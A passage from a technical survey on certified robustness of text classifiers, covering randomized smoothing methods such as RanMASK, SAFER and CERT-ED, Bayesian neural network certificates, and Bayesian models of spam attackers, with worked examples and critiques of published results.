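S-GBT is better in three of the four comparisons if both methods use the paper's definition, but worse in all four if the GBM figures cover all texts. The IBP figures support the second reading. The convolutional network trained with IBP has an accuracy of 81.7% on clean IMDB texts and 76.0% under the genetic attack, close to the 81% and 75.0% that Jia and colleagues reported for all test reviews. Under the paper's definition, the 76.0% would correspond to only 62% of all texts, well below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified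 for a similar network. This is not conclusive, because the two experiments may differ in their word lists.

S-GBT also lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB to 79.4%, compared with 90.2% for GBM and 89.7% for ordinary training. The LSTM's accuracy fell much less, from 89.1% with ordinary training to 88.4% with S-GBT.

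## Statistical certificates from randomly altered texts

Interval bounds, linear bounds and Lipschitz constants all depend on a network's weights, and most of them loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

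The proof compares the votes on the original text with those on the attacked text. If an attacker changes only a few words, the random alterations often remove all of those words, and the copies of the two texts are then identical. A network gives identical copies the same label, so the attack can change only the votes of the other copies. If the winning label would keep its majority even after losing all of those votes, no attack of that size can change the result.

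Networks tend to classify altered texts badly unless they have trained on them, so researchers first train the network on randomly altered copies, which is called data augmentation. Smoothing also alters texts randomly when the classifier is in use, which makes a proof possible. IBP could certify very few film reviews for the networks that Jia and colleagues trained with data augmentation, but those networks classified each review once, without taking a vote over altered copies.

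### Random masking

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, a method that replaces random words with a placeholder. It suits BERT and RoBERTa because these networks learned to fill in such placeholders during pretraining.

Suppose a text x has h words and each copy keeps k of them, in random positions. Let p(x) be the share of all possible copies that the network labels correctly. An attacker changes d words to produce x′. The number of ways to choose k positions is C(h, k), and C(h − d, k) of these choices avoid every changed word. Those copies are the same for x and x′, so the share of copies that can differ is

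Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Let β, the overlap factor, be the share of these differing copies that had the correct label before the attack. In the worst case they all now get a wrong label. Copies that already had a wrong label cost the correct class nothing, so

p(x′) ≥ p(x) − βΔ

If the right-hand side is above 0.5, the correct label keeps its majority. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove this step by step in an earlier version of the paper. The value of Δ depends on how many words change but not on what replaces them, so the certificate needs no list of synonyms and also covers misspellings and unrelated words. The value of β depends on which words the attacker picks, but setting it to 1 is always safe.

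The network usually can't label every possible copy, so the program computes a lower confidence bound on p(x) from a random sample and uses that in its place. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, the smallest true share compatible with the observed votes at the chosen confidence level. If all n sampled copies agree, the bound L satisfies Lⁿ = α, where α is the accepted risk of error.

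### A worked example

In this example, each copy of a 20-word text keeps two randomly chosen words, and the classifier labels all 1,000 sampled copies correctly. With α at 0.001, the lower bound on the true share of copies labeled correctly is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. There are C(20, 2) = 190 ways to choose the two words. The table sets β to 1 and shows how the guaranteed share of the vote falls as the attacker changes more words.

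| Changed words | Pairs that avoid them | Share of copies that can differ | Guaranteed share for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.100 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | 0.709 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | 0.546 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | 0.472 |

The certificate therefore covers changes to any five words. Using more copies would not extend it to six, because even a true share of 1 would leave only 0.479 after six changes. If there were only 100 copies and all agreed, the lower bound would be 0.933 and the certificate would cover four words. If only 800 of the 1,000 copies had the correct label, the bound would be about 0.76 and the certificate would cover two words.

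Such complete agreement is unlikely in practice, because the network would have to give the right label for nearly all of the 190 pairs, including pairs like "the" and "of". A text this short doesn't need sampling, since a program could run the network on all 190 pairs and get the exact share. But keeping four words of a 40-word text gives 91,390 possible copies.

Keeping fewer words makes Δ smaller but gives the network less text to base its prediction on. Δ is smallest when only one word is kept, where it equals d/h, so masking can never certify changes to half or more of the words, such as one change in a two-word text.

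### Two problems with the RanMASK radii

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 texts each from AG News and SST. For each text, they used 1,000 randomly masked copies to predict a label and 5,000 more to certify it, with an error risk of 5%. The table gives accuracy and the published median radius, which is the number of changed words that the certificate covers for at least half of all test texts.

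| Share of words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News published radius | SST accuracy | SST published radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

These radii appear to be one word too high. With 40% of the words masked, each word appears in 60% of the copies, so changing one word can affect 60% of the votes. The guaranteed share is then at most 0.4 by the paper's formula, so a radius of 1 is impossible. The published algorithm raises d until the check fails, then returns that d instead of the last one that passed. A later test of RanMASK on AG News, in the CERT-ED paper described below, found median radii of 2 at 80% masking and 4 at 95%, whereas Zeng and colleagues list 3 and 5. The main results of five words on AG News and two on SST should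 probably be four and one.

Another problem is that Zeng and colleagues estimate the overlap factor β by p(x) instead of setting it to 1. They do so because the two were nearly equal when averaged over random sets of changed words, but an attacker doesn't choose words at random. Take a 20-word text where each copy keeps one word, and suppose that 14 of the words lead to the correct label and six to a wrong one. Then p(x) is 0.7. If five words are changed, Δ is 0.25 and the estimated lower bound on the correct label's share of the vote is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.525, enough for a certificate. But an attacker who changes five of the 14 helpful words leaves only nine, or 45% of the vote, and the label flips. With β set to 1, the certificate correctly covers only three changed words.

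The shortcut makes little difference when nearly all copies agree, because p(x) is then close to 1. But if each copy of a 40-word text keeps four words and 90% of the copies agree, the shortcut certifies five word substitutions, while the strict formula certifies four.

### Known lists of synonyms

RanMASK lets the attacker replace a word with any other, so it can certify only a few changed words. If the defender knows the substitution sets, smoothing can cover changes to every word at once, as the IBP certificates for film reviews do. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces each word with one from a larger set of similar words, its sampling set. When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the sampling set changes, but the old and new sets usually overlap.

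Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's sampling set and that of any allowed synonym, as a share of the set's size. After a swap, the random replacements for the old and new words can be paired so that they are identical with probability at least q. The choices at different positions are independent, so whole copies match with a probability of at least the product of the q values, and

largest change in any label's share ≤ 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

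The attack can lower the correct label's share by this bound and raise the runner-up's share by as much, so a certificate requires a lead of more than twice the bound. The overlaps therefore have to be very high. If 30 words can change and each has an overlap of 0.99, the product is 0.74 and the correct label needs a lead of more than 52 points. If each overlap is 0.95, the product is 0.21 and no lead is large enough.

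SAFER gets high overlaps by grouping words that are linked through chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than K words, they all share the same sampling set and q is 1. The vote then depends only on which group each word belongs to, much as in the classifier that treats all linked words as one. In larger groups, each word's sampling set holds the K words in the group most similar to it. The table shows how K affects a convolutional network on IMDB.

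| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sampling sets preserve accuracy but overlap too little to certify many reviews. With sets of 1,000 words, nearly every correct answer gets a certificate, but the classifier gets far fewer answers right because the replacements blur too many differences in meaning.

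With the same lists of synonyms, Ye and colleagues certified 79.7% of the IMDB reviews using Jia and colleagues' IBP training, 1.5 points less than with SAFER. On Amazon reviews, they certified 24.9% with SAFER and 14.0% with IBP training. The main advantage of smoothing is that it also works for BERT, where it certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler is guaranteed to be at least that high only if the attack takes its words from SAFER's lists. TextFooler normally uses its own lists, so Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the guarantee covers TextFooler holds only under that condition.

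SAFER augments its training data with random substitutions and doesn't minimise any proved bound, yet its certified accuracy matches or exceeds that of certified training with IBP on both datasets. The training alone doesn't explain this, because the proof also needs the vote, which requires the classifier to keep making random substitutions when it is in use.

WordDP, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as a pioneering use of smoothing for text, takes its proof from differential privacy. This theory was developed to limit how much published statistics can reveal about one person. A random procedure has privacy level ε if an allowed change to its input multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. In a vote, the correct label's share can therefore fall by a factor of e^ε at most, and any other label's share can rise by the same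 factor. The label is safe if

p_correct > e^(2ε) × p_runner-up

When ε is 0.5, the required ratio is 2.72, so a vote of 75% to 25% is enough. SAFER limits the difference between the votes, while WordDP limits their ratio. If the random choices at each position are independent, the factors for several changed words multiply, so allowing more changes raises ε and requires a larger lead.

### Noise in the word vectors

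Smoothing can also add noise to vectors instead of replacing words. CISS, from 2022, adds noise to a network's internal representation of the text. The vote then certifies the prediction within a ball around that representation, and a certificate for synonyms also requires a proof that no allowed substitution moves the representation out of the ball. UniT, from 2023, works directly with the word vectors, where the distance between a word and its synonym is easy to compute. It also adds a training penalty meant to make the underlying network more robust.

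*Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing to four kinds of attack: synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It represents a text as a set of word vectors plus an ordering, then randomly changes both. Each certificate for insertions or deletions has two limits, one on the change to the vectors and one on the amount of reordering.

Those limits suit reordering better than insertion. A word inserted at the start moves every later word by one place, so the reordering grows with the length of the text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, calculated that the resulting certificates do not cover an arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words. *Text-CRS* can still certify changes that stay within its two limits.

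### Random deletion

CERT-ED deletes words at random, which lets it certify a classifier against insertions, deletions and replacements of any words. Masking can't cover all three, because an inserted word makes every masked copy one word longer, so no copy matches one from the original text. If random deletion removes the inserted word, the resulting copy could also have come from the original.

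Let each word disappear independently with probability p_del. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear with probability p_del^r, and the copies then match. At most 1 − p_del^r of the votes can change, so the correct label stays ahead if its lead is more than twice that amount. Solving for r gives

r = ⌊ log((2 + b − a)/2) / log p_del ⌋

where a is the lower bound on the correct label's share, b is the upper bound on the runner-up's share, and the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions. With a deletion rate of 90% and shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the formula gives 6.4, so the certificate covers six edits.

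The deletion rate, p_del, limits the radius, r. Even if every altered copy gets the same label, r can't exceed log 0.5 / log p_del, which allows three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%, however long the text is.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, using RoBERTa for both. They used 1,000 copies for prediction and 4,000 for certification, with an error risk of 5%. SpamAssassin is a set of emails for spam detection, and LUN and SatNews are sets of reliable and unreliable news articles. The table gives the results at the deletion or masking rate that the paper highlights for each dataset.

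| Texts | Average words | Rate | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
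| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

The medians on SpamAssassin and LUN are already the highest possible at a 90% deletion rate, so a better network could not raise them. Deleting more words could raise them, but it can also reduce accuracy. At a 99% rate, the maximum is 68, but the median on SpamAssassin was only 25 and accuracy fell to 84.2%. On AG News, accuracy at that rate was 25.1%, no better than guessing among four topics. With 99% deletion, a 38-word article loses all its words in about 68% of the copies.

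IMDB loses more accuracy than the spam and news datasets and has a much smaller certified radius, although its reviews are about as long as the emails. A review's sentiment may depend on a few words that random deletion often removes, while evidence of spam can be spread over the whole email. A certificate for arbitrary edits is also less desirable for reviews, because adding "not" to a short review can reverse its correct label.

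### Radii under different threat models

A certified radius of six edits is not necessarily stronger than a certificate for synonyms. The SAFER and IBP certificates cover changes to every word of a review, but only to listed synonyms. The CERT-ED certificate covers two edits to a typical IMDB review, but the new words can be anything. Neither certificate implies the other, because each covers texts that the other doesn't.

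The number of texts covered is not enough to compare two certificates. Huang and colleagues report this number for each certificate, and with CERT-ED it is at least 10¹⁴ for the median IMDB review. Jia and colleagues' synonym lists gave a median of 10³¹ versions per review. The synonym certificate therefore covers far more texts, but it does not cover even one inserted word. Most of the 10¹⁴ texts contain words that make no sense in context, so no attacker would need those texts.

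RanMASK and CERT-ED can be compared directly because a replacement is one kind of edit, so every text that RanMASK covers at a given radius is also covered by CERT-ED at the same radius. CERT-ED is therefore better on the four datasets with longer texts, where it had at least the same median radius and higher accuracy. On AG News the two had the same median radius, and RanMASK was slightly more accurate.

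### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate leaves too little of a short text and more of a long one than the network needs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that long texts keep about the same number of words on average, whatever their length. At the setting for SpamAssassin, they keep about 23 words, so an email of 228 words loses 90% of its words and one of 456 words loses 95%. For the longer email, raising the rate from 90% to 95% raises the ceiling on the radius from 6 to 13.

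The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The original and attacked texts can still produce the same copies, but with different probabilities, and the difference depends on how many words a copy keeps. The verifier therefore looks for the worst network consistent with the observed votes, one that correctly classifies the copies that the attack makes rarer. The result depends only on the lengths of the texts and the number of words they share in order, so the program can check combinations of insertions, deletions and replacements without listing any texts.

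A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table gives clean accuracy and mean radius for RoBERTa, counting wrong predictions as a radius of zero. CERT-ED uses a 90% rate, and the Yelp task has five classes.

| Texts | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
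| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report that the certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Much of that gain comes from deleting more words, which is also possible at a fixed rate. On SpamAssassin, the median certificate covers at least 10³⁹ texts with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate and 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. But CERT-ED at a 95% rate reaches 10⁶⁷, and its accuracy of 97.8% is higher than that of AdaptDel+. The effect of adapting to length is clearer in the plain version of AdaptDel, which deletes words at the same rate as CERT-ED in texts of average length and raises the mean radius by 14% to 32%.

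Certifying a text takes 5,000 runs of the network with either method. Deletion shortens the copies, so CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK. AdaptDel is about 20% faster still on SpamAssassin, where it deletes more words from long emails. Huang and colleagues also compare smoothing with the deterministic edit-distance certificate for convolutional networks. That certificate needs no sampling but gives much lower accuracy and smaller radii.

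### Large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can in principle certify a language model that is available only through a paid service. *CluCERT* tried this with GPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts each from SST, AG News and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A language model first ranks the words by importance, and the method deletes the less important ones until the text has a fixed length. The method then makes 1,000 copies by replacing random words with synonyms from WordNet and other lists, groups the copies by the similarity of their sentence vectors, and keeps only the largest group for the vote.

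*CluCERT* reports average radii of 1.58 words on SST, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 with the same shortened texts. SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the masked words, reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92. *CluCERT* was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them.

These radii are not proofs about the original texts, because the calculation starts from the shortened text but an attacker changes the full one. A single changed word could lead the model to keep a different selection of words, so one edit to the original might count as several edits to the shortened version.

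The proof also assumes that two copies are identical whenever none of the kept words has changed. This is true for masking, where a placeholder hides the changed word. But synonym replacement chooses substitutes based on the original word, so changing that word leads to different substitutes, and the copies can differ even when the word itself is gone. The paper also uses RanMASK's shortcut of replacing a worst-case factor with the observed share of the vote, which assumes that the network's answer is independent of whether a changed word is present.

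Choosing the largest group raises the agreement among the votes, as the theorem about grouping assumes. But to certify the result, a proof would also have to bound how an attack could change the grouping. The reported radii are better read as estimates of how stable GPT-3.5's answers are under random synonym replacement.

### Confidence, attacks and cost

A sound smoothing certificate can still be wrong by chance. The experiments with RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel all used an error risk of 5%, so up to 50 in 1,000 sampled bounds could be too high. The worked example used a risk of 0.1%. When all 1,000 copies agree, this stricter setting lowers the bound only from 0.997 to 0.993.

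The certificate also applies to the vote over all possible copies, while a deployed classifier counts only a sample of them. In the worked example, five changed words could reduce the correct label's share to 0.546. With two classes, a vote of 1,000 random copies would then be wrong about 0.2% of the time, but a vote of 100 copies would be wrong nearly 20% of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the same text could keep doing so until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

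Voting also makes attack tests harder to interpret. If nearly all copies vote the same way, a single substitution may not change the count, which then gives TextFooler as little guidance as an overconfident network does. Zeng and colleagues compared voting with averaging the copies' logits, which does reveal small changes. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, where ordinary BERT scored 5.6%.

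| Method | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 51.9% | 47.3% |

Masking 5% of the words can't certify a text against even one changed word, since each word appears in 95% of the copies. The score of 68.6% under the vote therefore comes with no guarantee, and the drop to 13.2% with averaged logits suggests that the vote mostly hid the errors from the attack. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged logits for testing. Testers could also run the adversarial texts found with averaged logits through the voting classifier.

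Time limits can inflate the scores of smoothed classifiers too. In the CERT-ED experiments, an attack that ran longer than ten minutes counted as a failure. CLARE, an attack that can insert words, ran out of time on every SatNews article against both smoothed classifiers, so their accuracy under attack equalled their clean accuracy of 91.2% and 93.2%.

The number of network runs is the main practical obstacle. IBP certifies a text with about as much computation as two runs, while smoothing takes 1,000 runs to predict a label and several thousand more to certify it. All the certification runs for CERT-ED and RanMASK took about 250 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. This is practical for a network the size of RoBERTa, but with a commercial language model every copy is a separate paid request. A user could certify only the texts where an error would be serious, but every prediction would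 still need the vote, because the guarantee doesn't apply to a single run of the network.

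## Bayesian evidence about the model and the attacker

While randomized smoothing adds randomness on purpose, Bayesian methods use probability to describe something unknown. They start with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before any data are observed, and update it with data to get a posterior distribution. The unknown quantity may be the network's weights, the attacker's behaviour or the share of altered texts that a classifier gets wrong. The Bayesian optimization attack uses the same kind of updating to choose its queries. The main certificates for networks with uncertain weights come from work on images and other non-text data, while models of the attacker's behaviour began with work on spam filters.

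### Networks with uncertain weights

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w, and training turns the prior p(w) into the posterior

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

where D is the training data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a realistic network, so programs approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) collects sets of weights from a long simulation, while variational inference fits a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian. To classify an input, the program draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each set and averages the class probabilities.

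Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties of such a network. Let T be the set of allowed inputs and S the set of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is robust on all of T:

P_safe = Prob_w ( f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T )

Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction. It holds if the final decision is acceptable for every x in T.

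A high P_safe is neither necessary nor sufficient for the averaged prediction to be robust. Suppose a text has two possible labels and three versions, and the posterior consists of three equally likely networks. Each network gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 on one version, different for each network, and 0.9 on the other two. No network is robust, so P_safe is zero, but the average probability is 0.7 on every version, so the decision is always right. If instead 98% of the networks give the correct label a probability of 0.505 on every version and the rest give it zero, P_safe is 0.98, but the average is about 0.495 and the decision is wrong.

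### The robust likelihood

Ordinary Bayesian training favours weights that give the correct labels of the training data a high probability. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replaced this probability with one that also depends on the worst nearby input. If σ_y(f_w(x)) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct label y, the robust likelihood is

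p(y | x, w) = E_ε [ min { σ_y(f_w(x′)) : x′ within distance ε of x } ]

where ε is a random distance. In the main experiments, ε is zero with probability λ and has a fixed positive value otherwise, which gives

λ · σ_y(f_w(x)) + (1 − λ) · min σ_y(f_w(x′))

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for training, so training uses a lower bound on it, which is the probability of the correct label under the worst-case logits from IBP. The bound still holds after averaging over ε because the weights λ and 1 − λ are nonnegative. The negative logarithm of this average is an upper bound on the robust training loss.

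For word substitutions, the minimum would be taken over the perturbation set. In the "good film" example, the original text has a score of 0.45, the worst allowed text has 0.15 and the IBP lower bound is −0.15. These scores give the correct label probabilities of 0.611, 0.537 and 0.463. With λ at 0.25, the value used in the image experiments, the robust likelihood is 0.556 and its IBP lower bound is 0.500.

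This loss penalizes texts on which the network fails badly less than the loss Jia and colleagues used. They average the ordinary and worst-case losses, while the robust likelihood averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on the original text but 0.001 in the worst case. With the same weights, averaging the losses gives 5.2 and the robust likelihood gives 1.5. However bad the worst case becomes, the robust likelihood loss can exceed the ordinary loss by at most log 4, or about 1.4. Training therefore tends to do little to improve the network on texts where it is far from robust.

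### Certifying the averaged prediction

To certify a trained network, Wicker and colleagues draw N sets of weights and run IBP once for each. They average the lower limits on the correct label's probability and, separately, the upper limits for each other label. If the correct label's average is the highest, no allowed input can change the decision.

The bound can be loose because it averages each network's minimum, and these minimums can occur at different inputs. In the example with three networks, every network has a minimum of 0.3, so the averaged lower limit is 0.3 and the certificate fails, although the true average never falls below 0.7. The certificate also covers only one fixed set of N networks, so if the program draws new weights for every prediction, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

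They tested the method on images only. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained networks with one hidden layer and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. After ordinary Bayesian training, the certified accuracy was zero. Training against PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, gave about 80% accuracy under that attack, but certified accuracy was still zero. Training with the IBP bound gave similar accuracy under attack and certified up to 75% of the digits. They also used tighter linear bounds, so the zeros do not come only from testing with the IBP bound. The best certified accuracy was 73% on images of clothing, and 50% on small colour photographs with a much smaller change of 1/255 per pixel.

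The 2023 method can check infinitely many networks at once. It draws a set of weights, places a box around them, and passes the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network together. If every possible output is acceptable, all the networks in the weight box are robust. The total posterior probability of non-overlapping safe boxes is a lower bound on P_safe, and boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound.

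Wicker and colleagues applied this to a system of 40 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another approaches. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions and called a region safe if P_safe was above 0.98. By this standard, 74% of the regions were safe, although the system's accuracy was 92%.

The published settings do not fit that result. The researchers used five weight boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations on each side. A Gaussian weight falls within that range 98.76% of the time, but each network has at least 625 weights, and all of them must fall within range for the network to be in the box. One box therefore holds at most 0.9876⁶²⁵, or about 0.04%, of the posterior probability. Five boxes hold at most about 0.2%, which cannot prove a value above 0.98, so the margin or the calculation must have differed from the description.

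Neither paper includes an experiment on text. A version for word substitutions could start IBP from boxes that contain the allowed words' vectors. If the layer that processes single words also had uncertain weights, the program would have to compute new boxes for each sampled network. At the speed of Jia and colleagues' certificates, checking 1,000 film reviews with 100 networks would take about eight minutes, so time is not the main obstacle for small networks.

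Model size is a bigger problem. With 100,000 weights, a single box that holds 98% of a Gaussian posterior has to extend more than five standard deviations in every direction, and bounds over such a box would be very loose. Using a finite set of sampled networks avoids the weight boxes, but the averaged bound would still allow a different worst-case text for each network, from among perhaps 10³¹ versions. HMC also becomes impractical beyond a few hundred thousand weights, far fewer than BERT has.

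### The claim of inherent robustness

Several studies had suggested that Bayesian networks resist attacks without special training. This had some theoretical support, because with unlimited data and infinitely wide networks, the gradients of the sampled networks cancel, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the code behind the experimental claims and found errors in the attacks. One study had reported that a network trained with HMC on MNIST was 97.0% accurate under PGD, but the corrected figure was 2.2%. For a network trained with variational inference, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.1% after correction. The original HMC results already suggested a problem, because accuracy was higher under PGD than under a weaker, single-step attack (96.0%).

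One error was converting the outputs to probabilities twice. With ten classes, a second conversion turns a probability of 100% into 23%, and the attack then follows the gradient of the wrong function. The code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction. Very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. In each case, the attack failed for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

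Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods. On MNIST, the HMC network and an ordinary network both had a clean accuracy of 99.3%. Under PGD, accuracy was 0.6% for the HMC network and 1.1% for the ordinary one. They allowed pixels to change by 0.3, three times as much as in the 2021 certificates, but they found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks when the allowed change was smaller. The theory about cancelling gradients may still be right in its idealised setting.

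These results are consistent with the certificates, which came from networks trained on a worst-case bound, but they show that averaging over the posterior is no substitute for such training. All these experiments used images, but someone testing a Bayesian text classifier could make similar mistakes. For example, if the classifier draws new weights for each query, TextFooler may rank words by random noise unless it averages over several queries.

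### Modelling the attacker

The first formal model of attacks on classifiers, from 2004, was a game in which each side knew the other's costs and methods. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects that people who attack security systems hide this information. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead puts probability distributions on what the attacker wants and believes, and uses them to work out how likely each attack is.

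The thesis illustrates the problem with 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam. The classifiers use only which of 54 chosen words each email contains. The table gives their accuracy before and after an attacker altered the spam, with no defence.

| Classifier | Original emails | Attacked emails |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% |
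| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% |

The attack exactly reversed the ranking of the classifiers. The random forest was the best on the original emails, but under attack it was only about six points better than labelling every email legitimate.

Even one added word can do similar damage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the attacker inserted a word common in legitimate emails into each spam email. The share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, and the filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%.

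*Adversarial classification* (2018) gives a decision rule for this kind of attack. Let x′ be the email that the filter receives and x an email that the attacker may have started from. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the filter compares

p(spam) · Σₓ p(x → x′ | x, spam) · p(x | spam)  with  p(legitimate) · p(x′ | legitimate)

The sum covers every original from which the attacker could have produced x′, including x′ itself. The other side has no such sum because the attacker alters only spam.

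In an invented example, 40% of emails are spam and the filter looks for two words.

| Words in the email | Share of spam | Share of legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|
| "Prize" only | 30% | 5% |
| "Prize" and "meeting" | 2% | 3% |

An email arrives containing both "prize" and "meeting". A filter that ignores attacks compares 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for spam with 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for legitimate email, and lets the email through. If spammers add "meeting" to half of the spam that contains only "prize", the spam figure becomes 0.4 × (0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.068, and the email is spam with a probability of 79%. A filter that accounts for the attack blocks the email if spammers alter more than about 8% of the spam that contains only "prize", so it needs only a rough estimate of their behaviour. But it also blocks the 3% of legitimate emails that contain both words.

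To estimate how often an attacker would make each change, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, simulate the attacker's choice. They draw at random the attacker's gain u(c) from each harmless class c, and the attacker's estimate p_A(c | z) of how likely the classifier is to choose c for an altered input z. The simulated attacker picks the z with the largest value of

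Σ_c u(c) · p_A(c | z)

Many such draws give a distribution of attacks. To work backwards from x′ to the original input, the program draws an input from a model of ordinary data, simulates what an attacker would do with it, and keeps the input if the result matches x′. It then averages the classifier's predictions over the inputs it kept.

The averaging step loses information. In the email example, an original with only "prize" must have been spam if it led to the observed email, because spammers alter only spam. But the procedure gives that original its usual spam probability of 80%, so the final answer is 65% instead of 79%. The simulation already draws a label for each input, and keeping this label would correct the error.

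Gallego and colleagues illustrate the problem using malware described by 76 yes-or-no features. An undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 69% to 53% when the attacker could change one feature, and to 42% when the attacker could change four. Film reviews would be much harder for the defence, because a random draw would almost never reproduce a long text exactly. For such cases the researchers accept near matches, but the result then depends on how they measure similarity.

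The method also protects only against attackers whom the defender's distributions make plausible, whereas a certificate covers anyone who stays within the perturbation set.

### Adversarial training and smoothing as limiting cases

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker by a channel, p(x′ | x, θ), the probability of turning x into x′ when the classifier has parameters θ. Their reactive defence leaves training unchanged and infers the original input at test time, as in the spam example. Their proactive defence changes the likelihood during training to

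p(y | x, θ) = E [ p(y | x′, θ) ], with x′ drawn from the channel

Adversarial training is a limiting case of the proactive defence. If the channel always produces the allowed input with the highest loss, the average reduces to the probability of the correct label on that input. Choosing the most probable θ under a flat prior is then equivalent to minimising the sum of the worst-case losses.

Randomized smoothing is a limiting case of the reactive defence in which the channel adds Gaussian noise, every original is equally plausible beforehand, and the network has one fixed set of weights. By Bayes' rule, the original then follows a Gaussian distribution centred on x′, so the defence averages the network's predictions over noisy copies of x′. For text, the same argument leads to averaging over random synonym replacements, provided that each word is as likely to turn into its synonym as the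 reverse. Treating all originals as equally plausible is unrealistic for language, where most combinations of words are implausible. The argument also gives only the prediction, and a certificate still requires a proof of how far an attack can shift the average.

To simplify training, Arce and colleagues maximise the average of log p(y | x′, θ). If the channel replaces words at random without regard to the network, this is data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies. Data augmentation and adversarial training then differ only in how the channel distributes probability over the altered texts. Suppose a text has 1,024 equally likely versions, and the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on all of them except one, where it has 0.01. The average loss is 0.110, barely above the 0.105 it would be without the bad version, while the worst-case loss is 4.6.

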